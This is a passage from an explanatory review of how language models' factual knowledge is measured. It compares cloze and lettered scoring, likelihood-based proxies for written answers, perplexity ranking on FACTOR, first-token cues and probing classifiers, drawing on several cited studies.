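One comparison ranked six Norwegian models using two reasonable scoring setups. The first used cloze scoring and accuracy, and the second used lettered scoring and answer probability. The rankings were nearly reversed, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6, which means they disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models if there were no ties. A model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 came first under one setup and last under the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top, so a developer's choice of training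 text would have depended on the setup.

The two setups also differed in how they normalised log-probabilities, rescaled the results and averaged them over tasks, so the choice of score may not be the only cause of the reversal. With lettered scoring, a small model can raise its answer probability by learning to reply with a letter, even if it doesn't know the answer.

Qian and colleagues warn that their three criteria identify informative signals, not necessarily valid measures of a model's quality. A score could meet all three and still measure only a narrow ability, or fail to reflect differences in the training text that matter later. Some choices also improve a criterion even when the model is no better. For example, taking the best result from several prompts widens the margin over chance partly because the highest of several noisy scores is usually above their average, even for a model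 that is guessing.

Answer probability has a similar advantage, because the study sets its chance level at zero. In the earlier Australian example, "Canberra" had a log-probability of −12 even without the question. Dividing that by the word's eight characters and converting back to a probability gives 0.22, well above zero.

### Replacing written answers with probabilities

A score can also be steady without reflecting what a model writes. *From Understanding to Generation* examined this by converting four tests with written answers into two forms that need less compute. The first ranks the correct answer against distractors by length-normalised probability, and the second sums the log-likelihoods of the correct answers alone. The distractors were either answers to other questions or plausible alternatives, mostly written by a Llama model. The study used checkpoints of eight base models with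 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The next table shows how strongly the scores that take less compute correlated with the original ones. The first figure in each cell is the average correlation over the course of a model's training, and the second is the correlation between rankings of the models. The ranking results use plausible distractors, except on SQuAD, where the distractors are answers to other questions about the same passage.

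| Test | Candidate ranking | Likelihood of the correct answer | Speed-up, ranking / likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 2× / 6× |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.87 / 0.90 | −0.58 / −0.90 | 13× / 21× |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.19 / 0.80 | 6× / 17× |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.86 / 0.70 | −0.19 / −0.43 | 131× / 176× |

The faster versions cut running time by a factor of more than 35 on average. The reduction was largest for code, where a test that took nearly two hours finished in under a minute. Scores from candidate ranking tracked the scores for written answers well on all four tests, and random distractors worked about as well as plausible ones. The rankings of models are less certain because so few models were compared. A correlation of 0.80 between rankings had a p-value of 0.10, which is not statistically significant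 by the usual standard.

On TriviaQA, the total log-likelihood of the correct answers fell during training while the model's written answers improved. The study does not explain why. One possible reason is that a sum of logarithms gives great weight to very improbable answers. Suppose the correct answer to one question rises in probability from 0.1 to 0.5, while the correct answer to another falls from 0.001 to 0.000001. The average probability rises from about 0.05 to 0.25, but the total log-likelihood falls from −9.2 to −14.5.

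This may partly explain why the result differs from that of Qian and colleagues' study, in which answer probability did well, because that study averaged probabilities rather than their logarithms. The two studies also had different aims, as one was meant to find a steady signal and the other a substitute for written answers.

In mathematics, the likelihood score worked well only when the reference included its reasoning steps. Without them, the average correlation during training on GSM8K fell from 0.81 to 0.13. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, also used full worked solutions and found that the solutions' average probability closely followed the share of GSM8K problems that models solved. The fitted relationship stayed stable even when estimated from models trained with about 100,000 times less computation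 than the target model. Its forecasts for the target were about as accurate as those based on computation alone.

*From Understanding to Generation* recommends still testing written answers occasionally. It used the three previous checkpoints to estimate the relationship between ranking scores and written-answer scores, then predicted the next checkpoint's written-answer score from its ranking score. The predictions were off by at most 5.4 percentage points.

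### Matching averages, different questions

The correlations can be this high even though ranked and written answers to individual questions often disagree. The next table gives an invented example in which the two verdicts on each question are unrelated.

| Checkpoint | Correct in writing | Correct by ranking | Questions with the same verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 50% |
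| 3 | 70% | 80% | 62% |

The two averages have a correlation of exactly 1, because each 20-point rise in the score for written answers comes with a 15-point rise in the score for ranking candidates. But on individual questions, the two methods give the same verdict only as often as chance predicts.

Training improves many abilities at once, so scores on unrelated questions often rise together. In *From Understanding to Generation*, multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU correlated with written TriviaQA scores at 0.85 during training, and the model rankings on the two tests correlated at 0.90. Although MMLU consists of different questions, it tracked the written TriviaQA scores about as closely as the multiple-choice version of TriviaQA did. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, correlated with written SQuAD scores at 0.79 during training, but the model rankings on those two tests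 correlated at −0.30.

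## What each score shows about a model's knowledge

A model may write "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, yet give "Canberra" the lowest perplexity of any candidate on a list. Its answer is then wrong under text matching but right under candidate ranking. Whether the model knows the answer depends on what "knows" means, and researchers use the word in three main senses.

| Sense | What the model does | Ways to test it |
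|---|---|---|
| Producing | Writes a correct answer without options or hints | Exact match, token F1, answer matching |
| Preferring | Scores the correct answer above the wrong ones on a list | Candidate ranking |
| Encoding | Holds the fact in a form that some method can draw out | Familiar context, hints, classifiers that read the model's internal state |

Exact match and token F1 test whether a model produces an answer, but their scores also depend on how the answer is worded. Answer matching depends less on wording. Candidate ranking shows only which of the listed answers has the lowest perplexity under the model. Whether a model counts as encoding a fact depends on the method used to elicit it. If a method elicits the fact, the model encodes it, but if the method fails, another might still succeed, so these tests can't prove that a fact is absent.

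### Four combinations of writing and ranking

If a model writes "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital and also ranks it first among the candidates, the simplest explanation is that it knows the answer. But the written answer and the ranking both come from the same next-token probabilities, so one does not independently confirm the other. For example, a model that favours "Paris" for any question about a French city will get both right whenever the answer is Paris.

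A model may also write "Canberra" but rank "Sydney" first. The evaluator may have listed the answer as "Canberra, Australian Capital Territory", a wording the model finds improbable. The model may have reasoned before it wrote the answer, which ranking doesn't allow. Or sampling may have produced "Canberra" by chance, even though "Sydney" was more probable.

If a model asked for Australia's capital writes "Sydney" but ranks "Canberra" first among the candidates, the distractors may have been too weak. A list of "Canberra", "Vienna" and "Nairobi" leaves out the mistake the model makes. If "Sydney" is on the list and "Canberra" still ranks first, the model may recognise the answer but fail to recall it, or the length correction may have favoured "Canberra". The two scores can also disagree because of the grading, since exact match would reject a correct written answer such as "Canberra, ACT".

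When both results are wrong, the obvious explanation is that the model doesn't know the fact. It's also possible that the reference answer is out of date, or that the model encodes the fact but needs a hint or some reasoning to produce it.

### Ranking true and false sentences

FACTOR, an early test, provides data on how often these combinations occur. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and had InstructGPT write three false versions of each passage's next sentence. The model passes if the true sentence has the lowest perplexity. In one example, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and a false version changes the year to 1987. Such small edits keep the sentences nearly equal in length and style, so length and style affect the ranking much less than they do with names.

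The test was meant to improve on corpus perplexity, which averages over every token in a text, including many that state no fact. The measures disagreed on two models.

| | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| True sentence ranked first | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| Written claims that were true | 24.8% | 38.8% |

GPT-J-6B predicted Wikipedia slightly better but did worse at choosing the true sentence and at writing true claims. For the last row, the models received each passage and the next sentence up to the point where a true and a false version diverged. People then judged whether the models' continuations stated the fact correctly. More than half of the continuations did not address the fact, and the percentages exclude them.

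Muhlgay and colleagues also report how often the written claim was true, depending on whether the model had ranked the true sentence above the false one. OPT-66B's claims were true 46.6% of the time when it had and 4.6% when it had not. For GPT-J-6B, the figures were 30.0% and 10.5%. Combining these rates with the published averages gives a rough estimate of how common each of the four results was.

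| Ranking | Written claim | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | True | 22% | 38% |
| Right | False | 51% | 43% |
| Wrong | True | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong | False | 24% | 18% |

Both models most often ranked the candidates correctly but then wrote a false claim. Guessing explains part of this, because each ranking had only two candidates. After correction for chance, GPT-J-6B ranked about 47% of the pairs correctly and OPT-66B about 63%, still well above the share of each model's written claims that were true. A wrong ranking was therefore strong evidence that the model would not write the fact, but a correct ranking was only weak evidence that it would.

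More recent work also finds that lower perplexity does not guarantee more accurate writing. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-J-6B on Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single text. On science topics, the private version often had lower perplexity, but an automatic fact-checker found support for slightly fewer of its claims (53.6%, compared with 56.1% for the other version).

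*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) used FACTOR to compare base models with retrieval models, which are built from them to find relevant documents for a search. The base models typically chose the true sentence 60% to 70% of the time by lowest perplexity. Most of the retrievers scored only 25% to 35%, close to the chance level of 25%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training for retrieval may have reduced the models' factual knowledge. But the retrievers were also scored differently, by choosing the sentence whose numerical representation was most similar to the passage's. They may still contain the facts in a form that similarity scores do not detect.

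### When the right answer loses at the first token

A model can give a correct answer substantial probability and still write something else. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the answer's possible first tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131, a total of 0.490. It gave "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, 0.312. Greedy decoding compares single tokens, so surface form competition within the model's own writing led it to choose "Mos".

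Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin a correct answer. In nine instruction-tuned models, this total was at least 0.2 for 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. They treat these as cases where the correct answer was available to the model.

That reading overstates the model's knowledge. In about 80% of these cases, the model started with a suitable token and then continued wrongly, as with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Since many names begin with "Adam", the probability of that token is weak evidence that the model knew the answer was "Adam Smith". Cases where the model chose a different first token, as in the cathedral example, made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

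The grading may also have inflated the figures. A program marked an answer wrong if it did not contain a listed alias, and Llama-3.1 70B got 44.7% of questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open right under this rule. Sok and colleagues used a model to grade answers and report that Llama-3.1 70B got 90.9% right on TriviaQA and 54.0% on NQ-Open. The prompts and question samples differ, but some of the answers the program marked wrong were probably correct and just worded differently.

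Split probability is mainly a problem for small models and base models. In the larger instruction-tuned models, a single wrong token was often more probable than any correct one. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size.

### Answers ranked first but never written

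Researchers can also look for information that the output probabilities do not show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by comparing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. Suppose a question has c correct answers and w wrong ones, and a scoring rule assigns each a number. Then

K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (c × w)

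For a single question, K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. For a fact, K is averaged over all paraphrases of the question. The scores can come from any scoring rule, so the same definition can compare the knowledge visible in a model's output probabilities with the knowledge in its internal state.

The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, wrote one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question, and a language model graded them. The candidates were these answers, plus the reference answer if the answering model had not written it, so the wrong candidates were the answering model's own mistakes.

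Three scoring rules used output probabilities: the total probability of the answer, the per-token probability (1 divided by the perplexity), and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The internal rule was a linear classifier, trained on other questions, that used the model's activations on the question and answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

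The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Total | Per token | "True" | Classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
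| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Ranking by perplexity selects "BMW" (1.15) over "Volvo" (9.1). The classifier ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

For every combination of model and question type, the classifier gave a higher average K than any rule based on output probabilities. The relative gap between the classifier and the best such rule averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples.

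Ranking candidates by total probability does not find this hidden knowledge. When the model never wrote the reference answer in 1,000 samples, adding that answer to the candidates never turned an imperfect ranking into a perfect one under this rule, because such an answer is almost always less probable than the mistakes the model does write. The reference answer could still rank above less plausible wrong answers, but that would be much weaker evidence that the model knows it.

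The classifier's success also calls for caution because it learned from graded examples. It may have picked up regularities that the model does not use when it writes, such as manufacturers' names often appearing in product names. When the classifier chose among the sampled answers, it raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the reference answer was added to the samples.

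### Recall as the limit in larger models

Classifiers of this kind need access to a model's internal state, which companies rarely provide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines both encoding and knowledge by what a model writes. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight sampled responses to each task.

By their definition, a model encodes a fact if most of its graded responses are correct on at least one of two tasks. One task is to complete the original Wikipedia passage from just before the answer, and the other is to answer a question placed after that passage. To know the fact, the model must answer four questions correctly most of the time without the passage. Two of the questions follow the direction of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reverse it, such as which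 band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models in the study, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning, and about 11% to 12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures made up a growing share of errors.

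The definitions create part of this gap. Encoding requires success on one task out of two, but knowing requires success on all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing 66%. This example exaggerates the effect because results for the same fact are not independent. Still, the size of the gap alone does not show that recall is the main problem.

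The pattern of failures is better evidence. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of those from little-read pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones. Reasoning helped reasoning models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and a far smaller share of those they had not encoded. These questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it already holds.

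GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when the questions were reversed. But when the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models wrote their choices rather than having the options ranked by perplexity, but the results also show that a model may pick out an answer it cannot produce.

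### Supplying the first token

If recall often fails at the start of an answer, supplying the start should help. Sok and colleagues tested this by starting the model's reply with the first token of the reference answer and letting the model continue. They used 16 models and counted only questions whose answers had at least two tokens, so the model always had to supply part of the answer.

On three English question sets, this cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of the errors, depending on the model. For 13 of the 16 models, including the largest, the share was between 40% and 50%. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, but every model gained at least three times as many correct answers as it lost.

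The cue also gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess "Paris" if told it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues first tried other beginnings, mostly with Llama-3.1 models.

| Beginning of the reply | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---:|
| First token of the correct answer | +9 to +23 |
| The model's most probable wrong first token | −7 to −15 |
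| "Given the question, my answer is:" | −0.7 to +0.8 |
| A random token (average over all 16 models) | −22.7 |

The benefit therefore depends on the token being correct. But these comparisons do not rule out the leak, because a correct token could give the model useful information while a wrong one misleads it.

In a further test, Sok and colleagues compared correct and incorrect first tokens to which the model had assigned about the same probability. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places, and started the answer to each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's top choices. Each token was correct for one question and incorrect for the other, so any effects of the token itself cancelled out.

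If the cue only supplied information, the model should continue "P" for Paris and "L" for London with equal confidence. All four tested models were more confident after the correct start on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the models favoured either start at random whenever they didn't recognise the correct one, these figures would mean that they recognised it on about 20% to 33% of the questions. Information in the cue may explain many of the other corrections.

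When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned without any hint, at least one of 16 sampled attempts was correct for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. This is separate evidence that the model could often reach these answers on its own, although some attempts may have succeeded by luck.

A language model graded the answers, and a hand check of 200 replies showed no bias towards those that began with the right token. Sok and colleagues also recomputed the results for all English questions with text matching. EM rose by 9.5 to 25.6 points and token F1 by 13.0 to 33.7 points. These ranges include one-token answers, where the cue is the whole answer. F1 can also give credit for the cue itself. If the reference is "New York" and the cue is "New", the answer "New Jersey" earns partial credit.

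Exact match (EM) on longer answers is therefore the stricter check. For Llama-3.1 8B, EM rose from about 49% to 63% on English answers of at least two tokens. On answers of that length in the multilingual set MKQA, EM rose for all 16 models in all seven languages.

### Is a preference among strings knowledge?

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the usual argument for candidate ranking. It proposes comparing the surprisal (negative log-probability) of "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". On this argument, the lowest surprisal for "Paris" would indicate that the model has encoded the fact.

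One objection is that the result shows only that the model gave one string a lower perplexity than two others. "Paris" is a common name and often appears near "France", so a model could give it the lowest perplexity without representing anything about capitals.

A pattern of preferences can answer this objection, though a single comparison can't. Suppose a model ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", and reverses the order after "The largest city in Australia is". The strings are the same in both cases, so neither their frequency nor their general association with Australia can explain the change. The model must be using the difference between a capital and a largest city. If its preferences stay correct across many wordings and against every plausible wrong answer, calling them mere string preferences explains very little.

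The objection also applies to written answers. A model that writes "Paris" has also selected one string over others, possibly for the same poor reasons. Anyone who accepts written answers as evidence of knowledge therefore needs another reason to reject rankings as evidence, such as the help that the list of candidates provides.

Gekhman and colleagues also argue for ranking many answers instead of judging them one at a time, because a model may recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Their definition of knowledge does not require the model to get related facts right, such as that Paris is in France. Someone who thinks knowledge requires such connections would need to ask the model further questions, whichever score they used.

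### Paraphrases, distractors and repeated samples

Paraphrasing a question shows whether a model's success depends on one wording. Gekhman and colleagues include paraphrases in their definition, but used one wording per question to save computation. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings in 104 statistical tests across 13 models and found no significant differences. Reversing the question had a much clearer effect, so testing only a few rewordings may miss an important weakness.

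An evaluator can also paraphrase the correct answer. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the true sentences in FACTOR to look as different as possible from the passages before them. Two retrieval models then got only about 30% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, which shows that their earlier success had depended heavily on shared wording. Wu and colleagues did not test perplexity ranking, which could also do worse if the new wording were less common.

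Harder distractors make a correct ranking more informative. In the Volvo example, all four scoring rules rank "Volvo" above "BMW engines", but only the classifier ranks it above "BMW". Adding distractors helps less if they are easy. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of candidates from four to 1,000 by adding sentences from other questions, their best retriever's accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%.

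A model's confidence distinguishes the correct answer from a typical alternative much better than from the model's own mistake. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B continue from each of 36 possible first characters. On questions where its original answer began with the wrong character, the continuation from the correct character was more confident than the median alternative 82.7% of the time, but more confident than the continuation from the model's own wrong character only 39.9% of the time.

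Repeated sampling helps separate reliable answers from lucky ones. If a model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it has less than a 3% chance of getting more than half of eight independent samples right. A model with an 80% chance per sample would do so about 94% of the time.

Requiring only one success has the opposite effect. A model with a 5% chance of being right on each attempt will get at least one of 16 attempts right 56% of the time. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the models wrote a correct answer at least once in 1,000 samples on about 44% of questions, but their greedy answers were right on only 21%. The larger figure includes questions that a model can answer correctly but rarely does.

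The share of correct samples is therefore more useful than whether a correct one ever appears. It also counts every correct wording the grader recognises, whereas ranking gives the probability of only the listed wording.
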